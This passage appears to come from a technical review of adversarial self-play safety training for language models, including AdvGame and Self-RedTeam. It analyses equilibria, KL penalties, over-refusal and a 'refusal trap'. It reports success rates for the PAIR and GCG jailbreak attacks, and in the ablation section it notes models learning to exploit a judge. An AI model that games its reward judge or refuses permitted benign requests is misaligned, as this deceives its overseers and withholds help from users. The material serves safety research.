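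Paulus and colleagues suggest that Llama was too weak an attacker to write enough convincing benign prompts in jailbreak style, so the defender had little practice answering them. They point to the similar fall under Self-RedTeam. They also mention that adding such prompts to the training data is a known remedy, which they left out to study the game on its own. The weak attacker is probably not the whole explanation, because two other versions of AdvGame on Llama, which differed in the learning algorithm, ended with compliance of 45.6% and 78.8%.

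The Self-RedTeam comparison on Llama also needs some caution. For Qwen, the team tested the weights Liu and colleagues released, and the results are close to the published ones. For Llama, the team trained its own copy from the public code. That copy complied with 72.8% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their full method. The two papers used different judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the copy over-refuses more than the original.

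AdvGame defended well against attacks that adapt to the defender and use readable language. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its attack, succeeded on 45.0% of the test requests against the original Qwen, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam and 7.2% after AdvGame. AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which searches for strings of tokens that are often unreadable. GCG succeeded on 25.3% of requests after AdvGame and 23.4% after Self-RedTeam. The KL penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary text, so its defender never trained on such strings.

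Selecting models by attack success alone would have favoured a much less useful model. LifelongSA, a method that trains attacker and defender in turns, reached 0.1% attack success on WildJailbreak with a similar Llama model, but that model complied with only 11.2% of the benign prompts and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard.

### Which change made the difference?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, its judge, its learning algorithm and its use of separate weights. The ablations on Qwen change some of these one at a time.

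| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version (DPO) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Another preference method (IPO) | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Replies from the latest weights, not the average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
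| Learning from numerical scores (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

The averaged weights and the pairwise judge mattered most. With separate scores, the training curves looked better but the benchmark results got worse, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

None of these runs negates the defender's reward while keeping everything else the same, so the gibberish argument remains untested. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the GRPO version of AdvGame, because both learn from numerical scores with the same family of algorithms. On Qwen, attack success was slightly lower with AdvGame on HarmBench (14.9% versus 16.8%) and much lower on WildJailbreak (22.3% versus 41.1%). Separate weights could account for some of the difference. On Llama, the GRPO version cut HarmBench attack success to 1.7% but complied with just 45.6% of the benign WildJailbreak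 prompts, so a non-zero-sum reward evidently does not prevent over-refusal by itself.

### What a general-sum game gives up

A game is general-sum if the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. Such a game has no single value, and its equilibrium strategies need not be interchangeable. A defender that is in equilibrium with one attacker may therefore do badly against another.

Suppose a defender redirects ordinary harmful prompts well but replies with gibberish to one oddly formatted prompt. With the swapped rewards in the table, the attacker earns 1 from an ordinary prompt and 0 from the odd one. It never sends the odd prompt, so the defender never loses points for its flaw, and the pair is an equilibrium. If the attacker instead received the defender's score negated, the odd prompt would raise its payoff from −9 to 0, and it would keep sending that prompt until the defender learned to handle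 it. Swapping the rewards removes the attacker's incentive to elicit gibberish, which leaves the defender under no pressure to stop producing it.

AdvGame's KL penalty reduces this problem, because an attacker kept near its reference model still occasionally sends odd prompts. Paulus and colleagues use the penalty to derive a unique equilibrium, but their derivation lets the defender's best policy depend on a seed the defender does not observe.

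How much a game gives up depends on how far it is from zero-sum. La Malfa and colleagues measure this by splitting the attacker's and defender's rewards, $J_A$ and $J_D$, into an opposed part $U$ and a common part $C$:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A - J_D), \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A + J_D)$$

The attacker receives $U + C$ and the defender $-U + C$, where $C$ is the part of the payoff they share. If $C$ were constant, the game would have the same equilibria as the zero-sum game with payoffs $U$ and $-U$. If $C$ varies by at most $\Delta$ and neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy, then neither could gain more than $\varepsilon + \Delta$ by switching in that zero-sum game. The paper puts $\Delta$ at 0.5 for the reward in its multi-turn system, which is a rough figure given that one term of that reward can reach 1.5.

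In the AdvGame table, $C$ is 5 for both the full answer and the redirection, 2 for the refusal and 0 for gibberish. With these illustrative scores, the players are exact opponents when the defender answers or redirects. Their interests overlap only in avoiding refusals and gibberish.

The idea of training attacker and defender on different objectives predates AdvGame. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers whose inputs an adversary alters slightly to cause errors. The number of errors changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot optimise it, and developers usually have both players optimise a smooth substitute. If the substitute never falls below the error rate, a defender that lowers it also limits its errors, but an adversary can raise it without causing more errors. Robey and colleagues therefore gave each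 player its own objective. Their method was about as robust as standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines as training continues. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), explains that the players need different objectives to preserve guarantees about the classification error. The underlying contest over errors was still zero-sum, so this work supports giving the players different training signals more than it supports giving them different goals.

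### Safety first, then helpfulness

The alternative is to make safety a constraint. Let $\mathcal{D}_0$ be the set of defenders that never fail, meaning that no attacker can bring about a harmful conversation with positive probability. In their work on mosaic attacks, La Malfa and colleagues propose choosing the defender in this set that solves

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}_0} \; \min_{\omega} \; H_\omega(D)$$

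where $\omega$ is a benign user's aim and $H_\omega(D)$, between 0 and 1, is the average helpfulness of defender $D$ to a user with that aim. The order of priorities is lexicographic: no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety.

In the two-prompt game, a defender belongs to $\mathcal{D}_0$ only if it never answers the harmful prompt, so $p = 0$. Its helpfulness is $b$, the probability that it answers the benign prompt. Maximizing helpfulness within $\mathcal{D}_0$ gives $b = 1$, which is the discriminating defender. This works even under a safety-only reward, where none of the equilibrium refinements could select that defender. With 20 benign prompts, the same method selects the one defender that answers them all.

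Judging helpfulness by the worst case can undo this. Suppose we add the message about unlocking a phone, which an owner and a thief send in the same words. Every defender in $\mathcal{D}_0$ must refuse it, so each has a worst-case helpfulness of 0, and the always-refuse defender ties with the others again. Averaging helpfulness over benign users would break the tie, because a defender would still gain by answering the other 20 prompts.

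La Malfa and colleagues prove that their watchman defender, which keeps a running record of safety-relevant information, solves the constrained problem under certain assumptions. Besides the conditions that make the watchman safe and helpful, they assume that helpfulness adds up turn by turn and that the benign user's prompts are fixed in advance. Otherwise a defender might do better by giving a worse answer now to enable a better one later. They also assume that whenever the record marks an answer as risky during a benign conversation, some attacker could produce the same record and turn any answer into a harmful result. Without that assumption, the watchman might refuse unnecessarily. They compare defenders separately for each benign aim, so under these assumptions the watchman is also the most helpful on average.

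A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every reply some probability, so $\mathcal{D}_0$ contains no such model. A developer would have to allow a small failure probability $\varepsilon$. This changes little in the two-prompt game, since the defender can still answer every benign prompt and can answer the phone message with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

### When safety depends on the conversation

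Changing the objective can't give the defender information it lacks. Some prompts are ambiguous, meaning that answering them is useful in one conversation and completes an attack in another. A defender that sees only the current prompt can't tell these cases apart, so it can rule out failure only by refusing every ambiguous prompt (see the burglar-alarm question). La Malfa and colleagues require both effects to hold whatever the defender said in its other turns, because the attacker controls only the prompts. If every useful conversation depends on an ambiguous prompt, always refusing is a solution to the constrained problem.

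A longer window of recent prompts fails in the same way if two conversations differ only in their first prompt. The paper's theorem about such windows excludes the defender's own replies, because the defender could otherwise encode earlier prompts in them.

A real record would sometimes be wrong. If the watchman misses a dangerous situation with probability at most $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ per turn, the chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$. If the watchman wrongly flags a useful turn with probability at most $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$, the defender keeps at least a fraction $1-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ of its helpfulness, provided total helpfulness is the sum over turns. Over ten turns, a 1% miss rate means the chance of failure is at most 10%, and a 5% false-alarm rate reduces helpfulness by at most 5%.

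Guaranteeing safety with little data can also force a learner to refuse many harmless conversations. Suppose exactly one combination of three pieces out of 20 is harmful, and the learner can check 20 conversations with at most five pieces in each. La Malfa and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, if the learner must flag the harmful combination with 95% probability, it will wrongly refuse at least about 60% of all three-piece conversations, on average over the possible harmful combinations.

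### Constraining a finished model

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, apply a softer constraint to a model that has already finished training. A frozen model scores each candidate reply by answering yes-or-no questions about whether it is helpful and whether it is risky. Let $M_i$ and $\Delta_i$ be the extra helpfulness and extra risk of reply $i$ compared with a safe fallback. A linear program then chooses probabilities $\pi_i$ to solve

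$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \le T$$

where $T$ is the allowed extra risk. The fallback scores 0 on both counts, so the solution is never less helpful than the fallback by these scores.

The cap limits average risk, not the risk of each reply. Suppose $T = 1$ and the only alternative to the fallback has $M = 3$ and $\Delta = 1.5$. The program gives the alternative a probability of two thirds, so the average extra risk is exactly 1. The published algorithm then returns the most probable reply, which here is always the alternative, whose extra risk of 1.5 exceeds the cap.

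Nguyen and Tran-Thanh rewrite the program as a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{0 \le \mu \le \beta} \; \sum_i \pi_i M_i - \mu\Big(\sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i - T\Big)$$

The opponent here sets the penalty $\mu$ for excess risk and writes no prompts. It sets $\mu$ to 0 when the defender's risk is below the cap and to the maximum, $\beta$, when the risk is above it. The cap is strict only if $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh any gain in helpfulness. The best solution often lies exactly at the cap, where a small scoring error can change the chosen reply, so the paper also tests a penalty that rises gradually around the cap. In an ablation on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the original linear penalty scored higher than the gradual one, by 51.4% to 43.7% on a 1-billion-parameter model and by 50.4% to 50.0% on an 8-billion-parameter model.

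The method was best or tied for best in 11 of 15 comparisons with other ways of ranking candidate replies, across five models and three datasets. These tests used short lists of candidate answers and had no attacker, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

### Keeping the game zero-sum

Choosing the best equilibrium by a second criterion is an established problem outside AI safety. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (2012) posed it as a two-level problem of minimising a chosen function over the set of equilibria. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2022), in *Optimal selection and tracking of generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, note that most existing algorithms converge to an arbitrary equilibrium, which may be inefficient. Their algorithm combines steps toward the equilibrium set with steps that improve the second criterion, and provably converges to the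 best equilibria of the kind they study.

Monotone games generalise convex optimisation to several players. They include finite two-player zero-sum games with mixed strategies, so a safety game small enough to write out would qualify. However, the main test case in the 2022 paper was an electricity market, and the guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, whose weights affect the payoff in a far less regular way.

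A follow-up, Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2023), in *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection*, uses Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a small multiple of the second criterion to the game and shrinks it toward zero. The same idea works in the two-prompt game under a safety-only reward. Let $a$ again be the probability that the attacker sends the benign prompt, and add a small reward $\tau$ for helpfulness:

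$$V = -(1-a)\,p + \tau\, b$$

For any positive $\tau$, the only equilibrium defender has $p = 0$ and $b = 1$. The attacker can still receive exactly $-V$, because the new term does not depend on $a$ and so does not affect its choice of prompts. Helpfulness is now a separate objective, but the game is still zero-sum, with a single value and interchangeable equilibria.

Unlike the earlier bonus for benign answers, the new term applies to benign requests that the attacker cannot withhold. Self-RedTeam similarly sends benign seeds straight to the defender, but its reward checks those answers only for harm and refusal. A developer could also score their quality, perhaps with a pairwise judge like AdvGame's.

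The weight $\tau$ on helpfulness has to be small enough to keep safety first. If an owner and a thief send the same message and the penalty for a harmful answer is 1, the defender refuses when $\tau$ is below 1 and answers when it is above 1. In any finite game, some positive weight is small enough to give the same result as ranking safety strictly above helpfulness. But in a neural network, such a small weight might have no noticeable effect, and a larger one could increase helpfulness while allowing some harmful replies.

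## Which equilibrium do the learning dynamics reach?

A training run starts from one model and changes it in small steps. Where it ends can depend on that starting model, the update rule and the prompts the attacker sends during training. Theorists have proved more about when learning in zero-sum games approaches the set of equilibria than about which equilibrium it approaches. Most of their results concern games small enough for a program to store the probability of every strategy separately.

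### Averages and cycles

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing its best single strategy against the same opponent moves. Under a no-regret learning rule, regret falls to zero over time. Suppose that after many rounds the defender's regret is 0.02 and the attacker's is 0.01. If each player adopts the average of all the strategies it has used, the amounts each could gain by switching alone add up to at most 0.03. This total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so the pair of averages approaches the set of equilibria as regret falls to zero.

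This argument gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Under a safety-only reward, a defender that refuses every prompt has no regret from the first round, because no strategy could have scored above 0, so it meets the guarantee without learning anything.

The current strategies may never settle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied rules that favour the strategies that have earned the most so far, with a smoothing term that prevents abrupt jumps. One such rule gives the replicator dynamics, in which the probability of a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. Under these rules, regret falls at least as fast as one over the elapsed time. But if the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting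 point. In the penalty game, if the kicker favours the right, the keeper learns to dive right, so the kicker shifts to the left and the keeper follows. Each player's average probability of choosing right approaches one half, but the current probabilities keep cycling.

Developers deploy a single model, so a guarantee about the average of strategies over training is of limited use. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks are hard to average over time. AdvGame uses a running average of its models' weights for deployment, but a network with averaged weights may not behave like the average of the networks' strategies.

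### Where the two-prompt game ends up

Safety games rarely have an equilibrium that uses every strategy, because in equilibrium the defender never gives a harmful answer to the harmful prompt. For games without one, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that play approaches the smallest group of strategies that covers all the equilibria. In the two-prompt game with a bonus $h$ for a benign answer, the attacker therefore ends up sending only the harmful prompt and the defender refuses it. The theorem does not determine how often the defender answers the benign prompt.

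The replicator dynamics are simple enough here to work that out. Let $a$ again be the probability that the attacker sends the benign prompt and $b$ the probability that the defender answers it, and suppose that the defender already refuses the harmful prompt. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -h\,b\,a(1-a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = h\,a\,b(1-b)$$

The defender learns to answer because answering pays, and the attacker learns to stop asking for the same reason. Differentiating the product $(1-a)(1-b)$ shows that it never changes. Since $a$ falls to zero, the final answering probability satisfies

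$$1 - b_{\text{end}} = (1-a_{\text{start}})(1-b_{\text{start}})$$

If the attacker starts by sending each prompt half the time, a defender that starts by answering 1% of benign prompts ends at 50.5%, and one that starts at 90% ends at 95%. If the attacker starts with only 10% benign prompts, the defender that starts at 1% ends at about 11%. The size of the bonus $h$ affects how long the defender takes to reach its endpoint but not where that endpoint is. If $h$ is zero, as under a safety-only reward, the share of benign prompts answered, $b$, never changes.

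The two-prompt game has infinitely many equilibria, and every one of these paths converges to one of them. Mertikopoulos and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they remark that their dynamics can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises. While the attacker still uses benign prompts, the defender gets a signal that moves it toward the oracle. The always-refuse and oracle equilibria become "indistinguishable to the learning dynamics", as La Malfa and colleagues call them, only once the attacker has abandoned benign prompts. If some benign prompts bypass the attacker, as in Self-RedTeam, the signal never stops and $b$ keeps rising toward 1.

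### Methods whose latest strategy converges

Two changes to the update rule can stop the cycling. Optimistic methods use the latest payoffs to predict the next ones, so each player slightly anticipates its opponent. Regularised methods penalise each player for moving away from a reference strategy, which damps the cycling.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyse optimistic multiplicative weights in a game between two policies, where the payoff is the probability that people prefer one policy's reply to the other's. They show that if some equilibrium gives every possible reply some probability, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium closest to the starting policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step.

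This rule assumes that some equilibrium uses every reply, which is false in safety games, so safety training can't rely on it to lead from a helpful starting model to a helpful equilibrium. In the two-prompt game with a bonus, the equilibrium defender closest to one that answers 1% of benign prompts also answers 1%. The replicator dynamics, which multiplicative weights follow closely when the steps are small, end at 50.5% instead. The rule is correct in this game only when benign answers earn no bonus. Chen and colleagues also mention a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that the latest strategy can converge arbitrarily slowly for a broad class of methods that includes theirs, even with two actions per player.

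Perolat and colleagues change the reward. If player $i$ uses policy $\pi^i$ and has the reference policy $\mu^i$, it receives

$$r^i - \eta \log\frac{\pi^i}{\mu^i} + \eta \log\frac{\pi^{-i}}{\mu^{-i}}$$

where $-i$ stands for the opponent and $\eta$ sets the size of the charge. One player's charge is the other's gain, so the game is still zero-sum. The latest strategies now converge, but to an equilibrium of the altered game, which depends on $\mu$ and $\eta$. To reach an equilibrium of the original game, Perolat and colleagues solve the altered game, make its solution the new reference and repeat. Each repetition brings the policies closer to every original equilibrium, by at least the size of the step they have just taken. The proof establishes that the sequence converges, and where there are several equilibria the first reference still influences which one it reaches.

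Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the charge into the update itself. In their magnetic mirror descent, each step balances three aims: high payoff, closeness to the current policy and closeness to a fixed policy they call the magnet. With step size $\eta$, magnet $\rho$, magnet strength $\alpha$ and current action values $q_t$, the new policy satisfies the following equation, in which the constant $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

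$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \frac{\log \pi_t + \eta\,(q_t + \alpha \log \rho)}{1+\eta\alpha} + k$$

If the step size is small enough, each step divides the distance to the solution by at least $1+\eta\alpha$. This guarantee disappears when $\alpha = 0$, and a simple version of the method is then known to cycle or diverge. The solution is unique but is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If the magnet is uniform, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best. Sokota and colleagues got close to exact equilibria in small card and board games by weakening the magnet over time or letting it trail behind the current policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that no convergence proof is known for either variant.

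### The KL penalty as a selection rule

Setting $\pi_{t+1}$ equal to $\pi_t$ in the last formula gives $\pi \propto \rho\, e^{q/\alpha}$. The same expression comes out of the KL penalty in ordinary language-model training, with the reference model as the magnet and $\beta$ as its strength. For a given prompt, the defender chooses probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

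With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is zero when

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimal policy under the penalty as the reference model tilted exponentially by the reward. If one reply scores $\Delta$ more than another, its odds against the other are $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times what they were in the reference model. If the two score the same, their odds don't change.

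The table applies the rule to a defender that can either answer or refuse.

| Prompt | Reference model answers | Reward for answering, relative to refusing | $\beta$ | Trained defender answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Benign | 1% | 0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Benign | 1% | +0.5 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Harmful | 60% | −1 | 0.1 | 0.007% |
| Harmful | 60% | −1 | 0.5 | 17% |

In the third row, the odds of answering start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by $e^{5}$, about 148, raises them to roughly 3 to 2. In the first two rows, where the reward covers only safety, the KL penalty selects a defender that treats benign prompts exactly as the reference model did, so any helpfulness or over-refusal in the reference model remains.

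Refusals can still increase without being rewarded. Suppose the reference model answers a medical question dangerously 30% of the time, answers it well 20% of the time and refuses the other 50%. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and divides their share between good answers and refusals in the existing proportions, so good answers rise to 29% and refusals to 71%.

The last two rows show how much harm remains under a strong penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, the defender still gives a harmful answer about one time in six. Any positive $\beta$ leaves some harm, because the exponential factor is never zero. Even a rate of 0.007% is about 70 harmful replies in a million attempts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents giving every action some probability as an advantage, because it stops the model from collapsing onto a few actions. In safety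 training, it means that the theorem of Liu and colleagues does not carry over to the penalised game.

A weak penalty also has a drawback when the judge makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when the checker is unreliable, the share of bad replies ends at either 0 or 1 without a KL penalty, while any penalty makes it settle at a single value in between. Suppose the judge wrongly scores one kind of harmful answer 0.2 above a refusal, and the reference model gives this answer 1% of the time. The optimal policy then gives it about 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, and almost every time with $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in Self-RedTeam.

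*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, applies the same kind of penalty to games between language models. Two policies compete to give the preferred reply, and each is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference, and its latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game with an error inversely proportional to the number of steps. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this equilibrium is unique because the KL penalties make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the uniqueness result to whole conversations and shows that the equilibrium policy can produce exactly the replies that the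 reference model can.

### Charging for replies or for plans

The table assumes that the penalty applies only to replies the defender actually gives, as in language-model training. The probability of a prompt then multiplies both the reward and the penalty at that prompt, so it cancels, and even a rare benign prompt gets the full tilt of $e^{h/\beta}$. Much of the theory instead penalizes the defender's whole plan, including its replies to prompts that rarely arrive. The reward from a benign prompt is then still multiplied by its probability $a$, but the penalty is not, so the tilt is only $e^{ah/\beta}$.

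In one example, the defender's reference model answers 1% of benign prompts, the bonus is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$. The defender refuses the harmful prompt, and the attacker's own reference sends each prompt half the time. If the penalty applies to each reply, the defender answers 60% of benign prompts at equilibrium, as in the table. If the penalty applies to the defender's whole plan, it answers about 7%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the share answered rises to 100% under the per-reply penalty but returns to 1% under the whole-plan penalty, because the attacker's probability of sending the benign prompt falls faster than $\beta$.

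Which equilibrium the learning dynamics reach matters when applying results from conventional games. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) reports Leal's finding that magnetic mirror descent and the method of Perolat and colleagues select the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which is the most random one and the closest to a uniform reference. One result that fell slightly short of maximum entropy turned out to be an artefact. In the two-prompt game, the defender in the most random equilibrium tosses a coin over each benign prompt. A language model trained with a penalty per reply would do better if benign answers earned a bonus. Under a safety-only reward, it would keep the habits of its reference model, which is seldom close to uniform.

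### Is AdvGame's equilibrium unique?

Paulus and colleagues argue that the KL penalty gives AdvGame exactly one equilibrium. The defender has one best policy whatever the attacker does, because its problem is strongly concave and separate for each prompt. Given that policy, the attacker has one best policy for each seed.

The first step works if the defender knows whether the seed was harmful or benign. In their derivation it does, since the optimal policy depends on the class, the seed and the prompt. The defender they train sees only the prompt. They acknowledge in an appendix that it has to infer the rest, and that the best behaviour requires knowing the original seed. For a defender without that knowledge, the optimal policy is

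$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_c P(c \mid x)\, \bar{R}(c,x,y)\right)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ came from a seed of class $c$, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over such seeds. The attacker's policy determines $P(c \mid x)$, so the defender's problem does depend on the attacker.

The effect can be large. Suppose the defender earns 1 for answering the owner of a locked phone or deflecting a thief, and 0 for deflecting the owner or answering a thief. Suppose also that its reference model answers half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the defender answers 88% of the time if 40% of such messages come from harmful seeds, and 12% of the time if 60% do.

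Uniqueness does not follow without the first step. The paper's argument makes no assumption about the rewards, so it should also cover a game in which both players want the defender to guess the class correctly. Suppose the attacker chooses between two wordings, both players earn 1 for a correct guess, and both reference models choose evenly. With $\beta = 0.1$, this game has three equilibria. The first wording almost always signals a harmful seed in one equilibrium and a benign seed in another, and the wording carries no information in the third.

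AdvGame rewards its players for nearly opposite outcomes, which helps make the equilibrium unique. If the attacker in the same game earns 1 for a wrong guess, there is only one equilibrium. Whenever the defender answers more readily after one wording, the attacker shifts its harmful seeds to that wording, which makes the defender less willing to answer there. These effects balance at only one degree of difference between the two wordings. The equilibrium is unique here because the players' interests conflict, not because the defender's problem separates into prompts. AdvGame's rewards lie between the two examples, because both players earn less for gibberish and for plain refusals of harmful requests. The published proof therefore does not settle whether the trained game has one equilibrium or several.

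### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs assume that the learner can compute each update exactly. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists the changes needed when the policy is a language model. The learner estimates sums over all possible replies from a few samples, so each update is noisy. It takes a single gradient step on each subproblem instead of solving it exactly. It also clips the log-ratio in the KL penalty, which biases the penalty whenever the policy has moved far enough to reach the clipping limit.

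AdvGame makes similar compromises. One of its variants builds on Nash-MD, whose blend of current and reference policies would require summing over every possible reply. Paulus and colleagues use the running average of weights instead, though this has no comparable proof. They also stopped each run after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first. The formula for the penalised optimum describes where such a run is heading, but the defender may still be short of it when training stops.

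Sokota and colleagues provide some evidence that regularisation still helps with neural networks. They trained agents by self-play on versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. To estimate how beatable each agent was, they trained an opponent against it for 10 million steps. Agents trained with magnetic mirror descent became harder to beat between 1 million and 10 million steps of training. Agents trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose code they had adapted, did not reliably improve. Both games have only a handful of legal moves per turn, so the results are weak evidence about language models, which choose among vastly more possible replies.

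### The refusal trap

Training can also stall at a policy that is not an equilibrium. Under the Self-RedTeam reward, a defender that always refuses would gain by answering benign prompts. But a reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the replies it samples, so it has practically no answers to learn from when the defender almost always refuses.

The problem is easiest to see in GRPO, which one version of AdvGame uses. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the replies are refusals with the same score, every difference is zero and the reward does not change the model. With groups of eight and a defender that answers 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. If the defender answers one time in a million, it happens in all but about one group in 125,000.

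Self-RedTeam compares each score with those of the defender's other replies in the batch, including replies to other prompts, so a refusal of a benign prompt scores below average even if the defender refused everything. The correction is still tiny, because the update is proportional to the gradient of the reply's log-probability, which is almost zero for a reply that is almost certain. When both replies are refusals, AdvGame's pairwise judge still has to choose one, and may favour the one that comes closer to answering.

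The time to escape depends heavily on the update rule. Let $p$ be the defender's probability of answering, and let an answer score 1 more than a refusal. Under the replicator dynamics, $p$ grows at the rate $p(1-p)$. Suppose instead that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and that training moves the single parameter $\theta$ along the gradient of the average reward. Then $\theta$ grows at the rate $p(1-p)$, so $p$ grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2$. The third row of the table is for training that divides the gradient by the standard deviation of the reward, as GRPO would with unlimited samples. Each entry gives the time until $p$ reaches $1/2$.

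| Update rule | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | 4.6 | 14 |
| Softmax gradient, one parameter | 108 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 20 | 2,000 |

A unit of time represents a different amount of computation in each row, so the useful comparison is between the two columns within each row. Making answers ten thousand times rarer triples the time under the replicator dynamics and multiplies it by more than nine thousand under the plain gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation greatly shortens the time in theory, but the 2,000 in the last row assumes groups large enough to contain some answers. With groups of eight, the time starting from one in a million falls only to about 380,000.

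A KL penalty does little to help the policy escape the trap. If the reference model answers 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty adds the equivalent of 0.92 to the reward for answering when the policy's answer rate is one in a million, which roughly halves the wait. The problem is worse if the reference model rarely answers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that when the reference gives a high-reward reply very little probability and $\beta$ is small, online DPO that samples only from its current policy may miss the reply for exponentially many rounds. If an answer earns 1 more reward than a refusal and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised optimum would give the two equal probability when the reference model produces that answer about once in 22,000 tries. With $\beta = 0.05$, that figure becomes once in 485 million.

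A real model may escape the trap sooner than these figures suggest, because learning to answer one benign prompt also makes it more likely to answer similar ones. The models Liu and colleagues trained also started far from the trap, since they complied with nearly all disguised benign prompts. The danger is greater for a defender if earlier safety training has already made it refuse almost everything. In that case, supervised training on good answers avoids the wait, because it raises the probability of replies the model would almost never sample.

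## What changes when one model plays both roles?

The learning rules so far update the attacker and the defender separately. Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so a step that trains the defender can also change the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacks and lets the model settle into agreement with itself, which they call self-consistency. Their experiments suggest that separate weights produce stronger attackers, but their theoretical argument has gaps.

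### What sharing saves

Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly because training two would either double the memory needed or require repeatedly moving weights on and off the processors. They also wanted both roles to start from the same model, so that it would find its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside attacker.

Self-play needed no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on fixed prompts, but it took 44% to 48% longer. The Llama model took 2 hours 43 minutes to train instead of 1 hour 51 minutes. The extra time was roughly proportional to the extra training samples.

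Before Self-RedTeam, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) described one model playing attacker and defender under different instructions in a language game. Each role is trained against a frozen copy of the model. Wang and colleagues also share weights between the roles, and they present updating the same weights for both roles as an advantage that forces the model to become both a creative attacker and a robust defender.

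### Two opposing terms

Training moves the weights $\theta$ along a gradient, the direction that raises an objective fastest. Let $J_D$ be the defender's average reward and $J_A = -J_D$ the attacker's. La Malfa and colleagues add the two gradients and obtain

$$\nabla J_D + \nabla J_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and replies $y$. The first term makes well-rewarded replies more likely, and the second makes the prompts that led to them less likely.

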